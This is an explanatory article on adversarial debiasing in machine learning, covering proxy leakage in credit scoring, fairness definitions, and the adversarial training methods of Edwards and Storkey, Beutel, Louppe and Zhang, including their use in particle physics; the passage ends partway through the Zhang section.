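# Adversarial Debiasing of Learned Representations, from Binary to Real-Valued Protected Attributes

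## What it means to remove a protected attribute

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that the internal numbers it computes, or its final output, does not reveal a protected attribute, which is a personal characteristic such as sex, race or age. During training, a second model, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from what the first model produces, and the training procedure adjusts the first model until those predictions are no better than chance. The technique dates from the mid-2010s. Most of the early work dealt with attributes that take two values, while a growing share of later work deals with attributes that take a range of values, such as age or income.

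There is a simpler alternative, which is to withhold the attribute from the model altogether. Consumer lending shows why that is often not enough.

### Why deleting the column fails

Suppose a lender predicts from an application form and a credit file whether an applicant will repay. US law bars race and sex from such models and restricts the use of age, so the lender deletes those columns. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective because of redundant encodings, which are other inputs that predict the missing attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, notes that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can do this. Inputs that look harmless individually can also reveal the attribute in combination, and a lender that checks its columns one at a time will miss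 such combinations. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, give an example from car insurance, where the colour and model of the car combined with the driver's occupation can reveal gender.

For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), staff tested whether a credit-scoring model that did not use age still relied on inputs that stood in for it. They built the model from 301,536 credit records linked to demographic data, then re-estimated it on people in a single age group, where an input that merely stood in for age should lose its weight. Scores for older people rose and scores for younger people fell, and the staff traced the change to one input, the length of a person's credit history. That input also predicted repayment in its own right, so dropping it would have made the model worse. The staff found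 it better to keep the input and give it the weight estimated from the single-age sample. Adversarial debiasing similarly changes how a model uses its inputs without removing them.

How much information about a removed attribute leaks through the other inputs depends on the attribute and the data. The same Federal Reserve study found no input that was a substantial proxy for race, ethnicity or sex. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) removed the gender column from 30,000 Taiwanese credit records and trained models to predict gender from the rest. The best model reached an AUC of 0.65. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The leak was modest, and the higher scores came from set-ups that kept age and marital status as inputs.

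Deleting a protected attribute can also make risk estimates miscalibrated, a problem separate from leakage. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* gives a stylised example in which women with three years of work experience are creditworthy and men with three years are not. Because most past borrowers were men, a model without gender data treats all applicants with three years of experience as if they were men and rejects the women. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found errors of this general kind in 79,251 loans from a US online lending platform. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they rebuilt a race- and gender-blind model from the same inputs. The rebuilt model overestimated the default risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, though US law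 forbids lenders from doing this. Adversarial debiasing is designed to address leakage and does not guarantee well-calibrated risk estimates.

A small simulation makes the leakage problem exact. In Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), the protected attribute S is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. A hidden quantity v scatters around S, and two measurements u and w scatter independently around v, each time with variance 1. The model sees S and u and must predict whether w is positive. Ordinary logistic regression yields roughly

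σ(0.7u + 0.7S),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Deleting S does not help much, because u is one unit higher on average when S = 1, and the predictions inherit the difference. Training against an adversary yields roughly

σ(0.6u − 0.6S + 0.6).

The negative weight on S cancels the part of u that comes from S, leaving the difference u − S, which has the same distribution in both groups. The model therefore needed S as an input to subtract it. A logistic model with u as its only input could have made its predictions independent of S only by ignoring u, which would have discarded all its information about the target.

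### The model, the adversary and where they meet

*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) uses notation that clearly separates the parts of such a system. The notation is applied to the lending model below, with the usual symbol for a prediction added.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the lending model |
|---|---|---|
| X | input | application form and credit file |
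| Y | target | 1 if the applicant repays, 0 if not |
| S | protected attribute | sex, or age in years |
| Z | representation, Z = h(X) | a list of numbers inside the network |
| Ŷ | prediction, Ŷ = f(Z) | estimated probability of repayment |

Letters differ across the literature. Zhang and colleagues write Z for the protected attribute, and Hardt and colleagues write A.

The encoder h is the part of a neural network that turns an input into a representation, and the prediction head f turns that representation into a prediction. Together they form the predictor. The adversary is a third function, trained to recover S, and engineers can attach it in either of two places.

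One option is to require the representation Z to have the same distribution at every value of the protected attribute S. Anything computed from Z alone then meets the same requirement, since a function of Z cannot contain information that Z lacks. As Kong and colleagues emphasise, any prediction head built on such a representation is therefore fair in this sense, including heads for tasks that nobody had in mind when training the encoder. An organisation could remove the attribute once and pass the representation on to others. However, the requirement is hard to meet, because Z may consist of hundreds of numbers and the adversary may exploit any pattern among them.

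The other place to attach the adversary is the final prediction, Ŷ, as Zhang and colleagues do. The adversary then receives only Ŷ, often a single number, so the condition is easier to meet, but the assurance covers only that prediction. The hidden layers may still encode S in full, and anyone who reuses them gets no protection. For a classifier, the adversary receives the predicted probability rather than the final yes-or-no decision, because training requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's weights.

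### Losses and gradients

Both models train by gradient descent. A loss function scores how wrong a model's outputs are, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise the loss fastest, and the training procedure moves the weights a short step the opposite way, many thousands of times over. Write L_P for the predictor's loss on Y and L_A for the adversary's loss on S. In the simplest version, the adversary's weights move so as to reduce L_A, while the predictor's weights move so as to reduce

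L_P − λ·L_A.

Because of the minus sign, the predictor's loss falls as the adversary's error rises. The weight λ (α in some papers) sets how strongly training favours increasing that error over predicting accurately.

What the adversary's failure means depends on how L_A scores it. Cross-entropy suits an adversary that outputs a probability for each value of S: the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value, averaged over people. An adversary that ignores its input can do no better than output the overall frequencies, and its loss then equals the entropy of S,

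H(S) = −Σ P(S = s) log P(S = s),

a measure of how uncertain S is to begin with. For an evenly split binary attribute this is log 2, or about 0.69. An adversary stuck at H(S) has therefore extracted nothing, although a stronger one might. For a real-valued S the same loss applies with a probability density in place of the probabilities, and an adversary that outputs a whole density is a density adversary.

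A least-squares adversary outputs one number as its guess of S, and its loss is the average of (guess − S)². Without Ŷ or Z, its best guess is the mean of S, which gives a loss equal to the variance of S. When it is given Ŷ or Z, its best guess is the mean of S among people who share that value.

### Three definitions of fairness

Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute:

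P(Ŷ ≤ y | S = s) = P(Ŷ ≤ y) for all y and s.

For a yes-or-no decision and a binary attribute, this reduces to equal approval rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1). Equalized odds asks for independence only among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ ≤ y | S = s, Y = t) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | Y = t) for all y, s and t.

In the binary case, the lender must approve the same share of good borrowers in both groups, and the same share of bad ones. Equality of opportunity keeps only the half of this that concerns good borrowers:

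P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1).

*Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts from census data who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model labels 70% of the men and 40% of the women as high earners, which violates demographic parity. It correctly identifies 86% of the high-earning men and 50% of the high-earning women, which also violates equality of opportunity.

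Researchers disagree about which of these definitions to use. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity allows a lender to approve qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, provided the percentages match. If repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor, whereas equalized odds always permits Ŷ = Y. In motor insurance, Grari and colleagues observe that if young drivers make more claims, demographic parity equalises the average premium across ages, so older drivers pay more than they cost. Equalized odds allows premiums to vary with claims. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) point out in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that statistical criteria protect only the average member of a group, so neither definition guarantees much to any individual.

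Changing only the adversary's inputs adapts it to any of the three criteria. Zhang and colleagues give it Ŷ alone for demographic parity. For equalized odds they give it both Ŷ and Y, so Ŷ helps it predict S only if Ŷ carries information about S that Y does not. For equality of opportunity they train it only on people with Y = 1.

### Attributes that take a range of values

Age, income and body weight are the usual examples of real-valued attributes. Skin tone is another when researchers measure it instead of sorting people into types. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025), for example, describes faces by the lightness and hue of the skin. The attribute may also have several dimensions. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) use data on crime in US communities, where ten continuous demographic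 measures make up S. A nominally binary attribute can also become real-valued when nobody has recorded it. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, so auditors estimate a probability from surname and address. *fairret* (2023) treats such probabilities as continuous attributes.

The definitions above also apply to real-valued attributes such as age, but they are harder to check. With a binary attribute, one can compare the averages of the two groups. If age is measured finely enough, however, no two people in the data share an exact value, so there are no groups to average over. Dividing age into bands restores the groups, but Kong and colleagues warn that good cut-points are hard to choose and that results can depend heavily on them. Bands also hide any differences between people in the same band.

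### Three strengths of independence

The alternative to comparing groups is to measure dependence between Ŷ and S directly, and here "no dependence" can mean three things. The weakest is zero correlation:

E[Ŷ·S] = E[Ŷ]·E[S].

No straight-line relationship connects the two. Mean independence is stronger:

E[Ŷ | S = s] = E[Ŷ] for every s.

Under mean independence, the average prediction is the same at every age, though the spread or shape of the distribution may vary. Full independence, the strongest condition, requires the entire distribution of predictions to be the same at every age, which is the definition of demographic parity.

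All three conditions can be expressed in terms of correlation. Zero correlation requires only that Ŷ and S themselves be uncorrelated. Ŷ is mean independent of S when it is uncorrelated with every function of S, and the two are fully independent when every function of Ŷ is uncorrelated with every function of S. The largest correlation between any function of Ŷ and any function of S is called the maximal correlation, or HGR (after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi), and is zero only under full independence. The three conditions coincide when S and Ŷ are both binary, so there was little reason to distinguish them while research centred on yes-or-no decisions about two groups.

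Full independence is not always the right aim. Petrulionyte and colleagues argue that someone worried about a systematic shift in credit scores may want equal averages across demographic profiles without needing identical distributions, and that requiring identical distributions can reduce accuracy for no benefit. Whether equal averages are enough depends largely on how the score is used. A lender that approves everyone above a cut-off needs to know what share of each group clears it, and cannot work that out from the averages alone.

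Mean independence is also asymmetric, unlike the other two conditions. Average predictions are equal at every age when E[Ŷ | S] is constant. A least-squares adversary attached to the prediction instead estimates E[S | Ŷ], the average age of the people who receive a given prediction. Either quantity can be constant while the other varies. At best, such an adversary tests whether S is mean independent of Ŷ, and it can miss dependence that a density adversary would detect.

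## The first encoders trained against an adversary, 2014 to 2017

Adversaries became popular in deep learning for generating images rather than for fairness. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained one network to produce artificial images and a second, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that an image was real. Training pushed the first network to produce images that the discriminator would mistake for real ones. Adversarial debiasing has the same structure, but an encoder replaces the image generator, and the adversary predicts a protected attribute instead of whether an image is real. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trace the general idea to a 1991 report by Schmidhuber, whose networks learned representations in which no component helped to predict another.

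The first encoders trained against an adversary were built for domain adaptation, the problem of using a model on data that differ from its training data. A developer may have labels for a large set of computer-generated images but none for the photographs the model will eventually run on. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained an adversary to guess from the representation Z which of the two sets an image came from (a binary S), and trained the encoder to make those guesses fail. If the representation has the same distribution in both sets, a classifier that works on one is more likely to work on the other.

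### One training step

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, set out the method in full. The system has three sets of weights: θ_h for the encoder, θ_f for the prediction head and θ_a for the adversary. Training looks for weights that solve

min over θ_h and θ_f, max over θ_a, of L_P(θ_h, θ_f) − λ·L_A(θ_h, θ_a).

This objective is minimax because it is minimised over some weights and maximised over others. The adversary's weights, θ_a, appear only in L_A, which has a minus sign, so maximising over θ_a makes the adversary as accurate as possible. The encoder's weights appear in both terms. A solution is a saddle point, where changing only one side's weights cannot improve that side's objective.

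For each batch of examples, with step size η, the three updates are

θ_f ← θ_f − η·∂L_P/∂θ_f

θ_a ← θ_a − ηλ·∂L_A/∂θ_a

θ_h ← θ_h − η·(∂L_P/∂θ_h − λ·∂L_A/∂θ_h).

The prediction head and the adversary each take an ordinary step towards a lower loss of their own. The encoder's step combines two aims, and a single weight shows how. Suppose that raising this weight slightly would increase the prediction loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 0 the weight moves down, which improves the predictions. With λ = 1 the combined slope is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the weight moves up: the predictions get a little worse and the adversary's guesses get worse by more. At λ = 0.6 the two aims cancel and the weight stays where it is. (The 2018 method of Zhang and colleagues adds a projection term to this step.)

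Standard software does not perform the encoder's update without help. It computes gradients by backpropagation, working backwards from each loss through the layers, and where two branches of a network meet it adds their gradients. Adding them here would train the encoder to help the adversary. Ganin and Lempitsky's solution was the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights to train. On the forward pass it outputs its input unchanged. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by a negative number. Written as a function R, it would have to satisfy

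R(z) = z and dR/dz = −I,

where I is the identity matrix. No real function does both, so Ganin and colleagues call it a "pseudo-function". With this layer in place, any ordinary optimiser carries out all three updates in a single pass.

The two papers use λ differently, which affects tuning. The 2014 layer multiplies the gradient by −λ, so λ scales only the gradient that reaches the encoder and doesn't affect the adversary's step. In the 2015 update rules above, λ also scales the adversary's step, so a small λ slows the adversary's learning too.

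Ganin and colleagues showed the effect on a toy problem with 300 labelled points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and 300 unlabelled points from the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the original points correctly but misclassified some of the rotated ones. The same network trained against an adversary, with λ = 6, classified both sets perfectly. Gradient reversal later became a common tool for fairness too. For example, *One-Network Adversarial Fairness* (Adel, Valera and colleagues, 2019) turns an existing classifier into a debiased one by inserting one extra layer near the top, adding a second output that predicts S, and reversing the gradient from that output.

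### Why an adversary at chance means matching groups

For a binary attribute, one can prove that defeating the best possible adversary removes the attribute completely. Let p₀(z) and p₁(z) be the distributions of the representation in the two groups, and let π be the share of people with S = 1. Hold the encoder fixed. At a given z the adversary outputs a(z), its estimate of the probability that S = 1, and the people with that z contribute

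−π·p₁(z)·log a(z) − (1 − π)·p₀(z)·log(1 − a(z))

to its cross-entropy loss. Setting the derivative with respect to a(z) to zero gives the best output:

a*(z) = π·p₁(z) / [π·p₁(z) + (1 − π)·p₀(z)].

By Bayes' rule this is exactly P(S = 1 | Z = z). Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula for π = 1/2.

The best adversary's loss is the conditional entropy H(S | Z), the uncertainty about S that remains once Z is known. If this adversary does no better than chance, its loss equals the entropy H(S), which happens only if a*(z) = π at every z that occurs. Substituting π for a*(z) in the formula and rearranging gives p₁(z) = p₀(z). The two groups then have the same distribution of representations, so every prediction computed from Z satisfies demographic parity.

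When the groups are the same size, Goodfellow and colleagues' result also says what happens on the way there. The best adversary's loss is

log 2 − JSD(p₀, p₁),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. Raising the best adversary's loss therefore always brings the groups closer together.

The proof is short because S is binary, so P(S = 1 | Z = z) determines the whole distribution of S at that z. This probability is also the mean of S at that z, so even a least-squares adversary would be enough, though it would not be when S is real-valued.

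"Chance" has to refer to the adversary's loss, however, not its accuracy. If a population is 67% men, and a representation assigns the value a to 60% of women and 40% of men and the value b to everyone else, the probability of being a woman is about 42% for people with a and 25% for people with b. Both are below half, so the best guess is always "man", which is right 67% of the time, as it would be without the representation. Demographic parity could still fail badly, because a model that approves everyone with the value a would approve 60% of women and 40% of men. The adversary's lowest achievable cross-entropy loss does change, from 0.634 without the representation to 0.616 with it.

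A more serious gap lies between the best possible adversary and the one an engineer actually trains. Edwards and Storkey describe what a limited adversary can guarantee, using a quantity from the theory of domain adaptation called the 𝓗-divergence:

d = 2·max |P(g(Z) = 1 | S = 0) − P(g(Z) = 1 | S = 1)|,

where the maximum runs over all yes-or-no classifiers g of some chosen type, such as linear ones. If the prediction head is itself of that type, the difference in approval rates between the groups can be at most d/2, since the head is one of the classifiers over which the maximum runs. If it is not, the bound does not apply. Ganin and colleagues accordingly require that the adversary be able to represent every function that the prediction head can. An encoder that defeats a linear adversary may still supply a deep prediction head with plenty of information about S.

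The theory also does not guarantee that training will reach the solution. Goodfellow and colleagues prove convergence by assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that training adjusts the distribution directly, whereas real training adjusts a network's weights. Dependence on the adversary was still a concern in 2022, when *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* warned that an encoder trained against a weak adversary may still leak the attribute to a strong one, and suggested training against a series of increasingly powerful adversaries.

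### Censored representations

Edwards and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, applied the idea to fairness in late 2015. They wanted a representation that one organisation could clean and another could use, with any classifier it liked. Their system has an encoder, a prediction head and an adversary, plus a decoder that reconstructs the input X from Z. All of these except the adversary train to reduce

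w_P·L_P + w_R·L_R − w_A·L_A,

where L_R is the squared error of the reconstruction and the three weights set the balance.

An encoder trained only against the adversary could succeed by producing the same representation for everyone. The prediction and reconstruction terms prevent this. Reconstruction also preserves information that later tasks may need, and because it does not involve Y, training can include people whose outcomes are unknown. But it conflicts with the adversarial objective, because X contains traces of S and the encoder must keep some of them to reconstruct X well. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) reduces this conflict by giving the decoder S directly, so that Z no longer needs to contain it. The paper also extends the approach to attributes with several categories or continuous values.

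Edwards and Storkey updated the adversary on one batch and the rest of the system on the next, because they considered it unrealistic to train the adversary to its optimum between encoder updates. If the adversary is too good, the encoder receives only weak gradients, because the loss of a confident, correct classifier barely changes when its input changes slightly. If the adversary is too poor, its gradients carry no useful information about where S is hidden. They also tried skipping the adversary's update whenever its accuracy exceeded about 90%, and the encoder's update whenever the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped. They offered no guarantee of convergence and described the balance between the two sides as unstable.

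They tested the method on two public datasets:

| | Adult | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 45,222 from US census data | about 100,000 from US hospitals |
| Input attributes | 102 | 235 |
| Target Y | income above $50,000 | readmission to hospital |
| Protected attribute S | gender | race, as Caucasian or not |
| Training records | 35,000 | 80,000 |

The comparison was with an earlier method by Zemel and colleagues, which describes each person by their probabilities of belonging to a set of clusters and arranges the clusters so that membership reveals nothing about S. Edwards and Storkey scored each model by

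accuracy − t × discrimination,

where discrimination is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. At t = 1 a percentage point of discrimination costs as much as a percentage point of accuracy. They varied t from 0 to 3. For each method they drew 100 random settings, picked the best on validation data for each t, and measured it on test data, repeating the whole procedure on five random splits.

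On the Adult data, the adversarial method scored higher at every value of t, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero at most values. On the Diabetes data, its advantage was statistically significant up to about t = 2. Discrimination fell roughly linearly as the adversary's share of the weight, w_A/(w_A + w_P), increased, until further increases made little difference.

This is good evidence that the method improved on the clusters, but weaker evidence that the representations were free of information about the protected attribute, because all the measurements concern the predictions of a logistic regression head trained together with the encoder. Edwards and Storkey did not train a new attacker on Z, although much of the reason for learning a representation was to let other parties reuse it.

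A second experiment removed text from photographs. The pair started with 10,168 photographs of faces, added text at random places to half of the training images, and trained an autoencoder to output images in which an adversary could not detect text. The training set never included the same photograph both with and without text. The results looked plausible at normal size but showed flaws when enlarged. The attribute S, the presence of text, was again binary.

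### How much data the adversary needs

The adversary can learn only from people whose protected attribute is recorded, and organisations often have it for few or none of their users. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, asked how many such people are enough. They worked at Google and were interested in recommender systems, where a user's race or age is usually unknown. Their encoder does not need S as an input, so S is required only during training.

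The experiments used the Adult data with gender as S, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and gradient reversal with a multiplier of −λ. The prediction head trained on all the data, and the adversary trained on a separate sample of 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 people (500 is 1.5% of the training data). Each result is an average over ten runs, measured on 8,140 test records. Without an adversary, the network was 82.3% accurate, and its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 19.1 percentage points.

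In most cases, an adversary trained on only 500 people reduced the gaps substantially. The published comparison of sample sizes uses what the group describes as one of the more conservative set-ups, in which the adversary trained only on people with low incomes, half of them women.

The ratio of men to women in the sample strongly affected the results. The Adult data are 67% men, so a sample of 2,000 in the same proportions has about 660 women, against 1,000 in a balanced one. Balanced samples reduced the gaps much more, lowered accuracy more, and gave results that varied less from run to run. In theory, whether p₀ and p₁ are equal does not depend on how many people each group supplies, so the effect must come from training with a limited sample and a given λ. This is a reason for caution when comparing results at the same λ across datasets.

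Beutel and colleagues also varied the outcomes in the adversary's training sample. If the sample includes both high and low earners, defeating the adversary pushes the network towards demographic parity. If it includes only high earners, the encoder has to hide gender only among them, which leads to equality of opportunity. As expected, training the adversary on high earners did most in the experiments to close the gap between men and women whose incomes were actually high, training it on low earners did most for those with low incomes, and using both improved all the measures. An engineer can therefore choose a definition of fairness by choosing the adversary's data, and may do so by accident, for example if S is recorded only for borrowers whose loans were approved.

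The finding about 500 people is encouraging, but it concerns only the gap in one network's predictions. An adversary that trains on the same 500 people thousands of times may learn their peculiarities rather than general signs of gender. The gap in predictions can shrink while the 128 hidden units still encode gender in a form the adversary never learned to use, and the experiments did not test whether this happened.

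### A density adversary for real-valued attributes

Apart from the censored autoencoders of 2018, the methods so far compare two distributions, one for each group. A real-valued attribute has infinitely many values, each with its own distribution to compare. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) removed the restriction to two groups more than a year before the paper by Zhang and colleagues. Its motivation came from particle physics, where physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions. The simulations depend on nuisance parameters, which are quantities whose true values are uncertain, such as the calibration of a detector. Physicists can safely use a classifier without knowing the nuisance parameter's value if the classifier's output has the same distribution for every value. Statisticians call such an output a pivot. With S as the nuisance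 parameter, this condition is identical to demographic parity, and Louppe and colleagues point out that their method also enforces fairness for continuous attributes.

Their adversary is attached to the prediction Ŷ. Instead of one guess it outputs a whole probability density for S, as a mixture of five Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves:

q(s | ŷ) = Σₖ cₖ(ŷ)·N(s; μₖ(ŷ), τₖ(ŷ)²), for k = 1 to 5.

N(s; μ, τ²) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and standard deviation τ. For each prediction ŷ, the adversary's network computes 15 numbers: five means μₖ, five standard deviations τₖ and five mixing weights cₖ. An exponential function keeps the standard deviations positive, and a softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The loss L_A is again the cross-entropy, here the average of −log q(s | ŷ). A mixture of five Gaussians can approximate densities that are skewed or have several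 peaks. For example, if a certain prediction is typical of both the very young and the very old, the adversary can place a peak at each end, whereas a least-squares adversary could only predict a single age in the middle.

Training repeats two steps.

1. With the classifier fixed, draw a batch of examples, compute the predictions and adjust the adversary so as to increase the sum of log q(sᵢ | ŷᵢ). Do this K times.
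2. With the adversary fixed, draw another batch and adjust the classifier once, so as to decrease the sum of −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ·log q(sᵢ | ŷᵢ), where P(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.

In their experiments Louppe and colleagues first trained the classifier alone and then started the alternation.

The proof that this works generalises the argument for binary attributes, with entropy in place of a comparison between two groups. Suppose first that λ = 1 and that the adversary is as good as it can be. Then q(s | ŷ) is the true density of S given the prediction, and the adversary's loss equals the conditional entropy H(S | Ŷ). The classifier is left to minimise

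L_P − H(S | Ŷ).

Each part has a limit. The prediction loss L_P cannot be lower than H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the target that remains when the input is known, and only an optimal classifier reaches that value. The entropy H(S | Ŷ) cannot be higher than H(S), and it equals H(S) only if S and Ŷ are fully independent. Hence

L_P − H(S | Ŷ) ≥ H(Y | X) − H(S),

and a classifier that attains equality is both optimal and independent of S. Nothing in the argument requires S to be binary. For a continuous S the entropies are differential entropies, which use densities in place of probabilities and can be negative, but conditioning still never increases them.

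Equality is possible only if some classifier is both optimal and independent of S, and often none is. If a lender's inputs include age and repayment rates differ by age, the optimal prediction P(Y = 1 | X) depends on age too. Louppe and colleagues expect the condition to fail whenever S directly shapes the boundary between the classes. The inequality is then strict, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and independence. Even when the condition holds, they had no proof that the alternating steps reach the solution with a finite K.

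"Optimal" here means the best prediction from X alone. A classifier that also used S might be more accurate.

### The toy problem and the jet test

Louppe and colleagues first tried the density adversary on simulated points in a plane. Class 0 points scatter around (0, 0) and class 1 points around (1, 1 + S), where S is drawn from a standard normal distribution. S therefore moves class 1 up or down, and the classes are easy to distinguish when S is large. A classifier trained without the adversary produced clearly different distributions of scores at S = −1, 0 and 1.

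Here theory predicts the exact value that the adversary's loss should reach. The entropy of a standard normal variable is

H(S) = log √(2πe) ≈ 1.419,

where π is now the usual constant. An adversary whose loss has risen to 1.419 is doing no better than one that ignores Ŷ and always outputs the bell curve of S itself. During training the loss did rise towards this value. The classifier's own loss went up at first, as it gave up accuracy for independence, and later came down again. By the end the score distributions at the three values of S were almost identical, with a small dependence left over. The boundary between the classes had become steeper, so that the classifier relied more on the horizontal coordinate, which S does not affect. The combined loss stayed above its theoretical minimum, which means that no classifier for this problem is both optimal and independent.

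The result supports the theory, though in an easy case. The attribute was a single normal variable, which five Gaussians are more than enough to describe. The loss of 1.419 was also that of the adversary used in training, and a new attacker could in principle do better.

The paper's test on realistic data used a binary nuisance parameter, S. A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a collision, and the task was to distinguish jets produced by W bosons, which may signal new physics, from the far more numerous ordinary jets. Other simultaneous collisions, known as pileup, add stray particles and blur the difference. S was 0 for events without pileup and 1 for events with an average of 50 additional collisions. Louppe and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme simplification, since pileup varies with the collider's running conditions.

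They trained on 150,000 examples and tested on 5 million, weighted to represent 1,000 ordinary jets and 100 W jets. The adversary trained only on ordinary jets, because physicists searching for new particles mainly need to know how the background behaves. They measured success by the approximate median significance, roughly the number of standard deviations by which a real signal would stand out given the uncertainty about pileup. This depends on the cut-off above which the classifier accepts a jet, so they compared peak values over all cut-offs, averaged over five runs. The peak was 7 without an adversary and about 7.8 with λ = 10. It fell again with λ = 500, because the classifier lost too much accuracy.

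Reducing the dependence on S therefore improved the final result even though it made the classifier less accurate. Physicists can choose λ by maximizing the significance, which already combines accuracy with robustness. Lenders and employers have no agreed measure that combines accuracy with fairness, so they still choose λ by judgement.

### From pileup to jet mass

Within months, Shimmin, Sadowski and colleagues (2017) used an adversary with a continuous variable, the mass of a particle jet. In *Decorrelated Jet Substructure Tagging using Adversarial Neural Networks*, they trained a classifier to find jets from a hypothetical new particle while keeping its output independent of the jet's mass. Physicists search for such particles by looking for a bump above the smooth background in the distribution of jet masses. A classifier that has learned the particle's expected mass will also select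 background jets of that mass, creating a bump even if the particle doesn't exist.

Shimmin and colleagues used a simpler adversary than a density adversary. They divided the masses into ten bins, each holding a tenth of the background, and the adversary predicted the bin from the classifier's output. As with age bands, the adversary could not detect differences within a bin. They set λ to 100. To keep the adversary ahead of the constantly changing classifier, they updated the adversary 100 times before the classifier started to learn, then gave it a step size 1,000 times as large as the classifier's.

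The benefit depended on how well the physicists knew the background. The table gives the best expected significance of a discovery, in standard deviations, for two levels of uncertainty about the amount of background.

| Method | 5% uncertainty | 50% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with the adversary | 5.05 | 3.67 |
| Ordinary network | 4.97 | 2.82 |
| Best single variable, corrected for mass | 4.01 | 3.19 |

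At 5% uncertainty a distorted background does little harm, and the two networks performed about equally well. At 50%, the ordinary network did best by accepting every jet, since any selection lowered the significance. The network trained with the adversary kept 82% of the signal and 48% of the background.

The classifier's average output was nearly the same at every mass, but the distribution around the average still varied, and strict cut-offs visibly distorted the background. In the terms used earlier, the output was close to mean independent of mass but not fully independent. When the group trained against the logarithm of mass divided by momentum instead, the output became flat in that quantity but distorted the mass distribution much more.

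The group then trained a single classifier to search for particles of many masses, with the hypothetical particle's mass as an extra input. If the adversary did not also receive this input, the classifier's output was independent of jet mass on average over all the searches, but not within each one.

Louppe and colleagues cite the study as a demonstration that their strategy works in practice for continuous attributes. It shows that adversarial training can make a prediction much less dependent on a continuous variable. But the adversary was a classifier over ten bins, so the study provides little evidence about how well a mixture of Gaussians would work on real data.

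### What physicists use now

Adversarial training remains one of several options. In *Machine Learning*, a chapter of the Particle Data Group's reference review for physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) present Louppe and colleagues' objective as a way to make a classifier robust to nuisance parameters. They add that its minimax optimisation can be difficult. *DisCo Fever* (2020) avoids minimax optimisation by replacing the adversary with distance correlation, a measure of dependence calculated directly from a batch of examples. Another alternative, moment decomposition, may be enough when an analysis does not need full independence.

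Duarte and colleagues describe simpler methods as widely used. These include uBoost, which trains decision trees to select events at an even rate across a chosen variable, and DDT, which uses a formula to correct a variable so that it no longer varies with the mass. Physicists also build training samples in which the unwanted quantity varies. To make a model robust to a nuisance parameter, they can instead give it the parameter as an input and deal with the parameter's uncertainty later in the analysis. This yields the most accurate classifier for each value of the parameter but makes the analysis more complicated.

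The review gives two warnings about adversarial training and distance correlation. First, these methods reduce a model's dependence on a nuisance parameter but typically do not eliminate it, so physicists still have to calculate how the remaining uncertainty affects their results. Second, a low measured dependence can be misleading. Physicists sometimes estimate a theoretical uncertainty by comparing just two calculations. A classifier trained to respond identically to both will make the uncertainty look small, but the true uncertainty also includes the errors the calculations share and may be much larger.

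## The method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018

Most of the early fairness encoders were trained against an adversary that took the representation Z as input. Zhang and colleagues gave their adversary the prediction Ŷ instead, as Louppe and colleagues had done in physics. They also changed the rule for updating the predictor and gave conditions under which the predictor satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds. At least three open-source toolkits now implement the method.

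### What the adversary reads

The adversary receives only the output Ŷ from the predictor, and nothing from its hidden layers. The adversary's other inputs, its training data, and the loss at which it counts as having failed all depend on the definition of fairness.

| Definition | Adversary's input | Trains on | Loss of an adversary that learns nothing from Ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Ŷ | everyone | entropy of S |
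| Equalized odds | Ŷ and Y | everyone | entropy of S given Y |
| Equality of opportunity | Ŷ | people with Y = 1 | entropy of S among those people |

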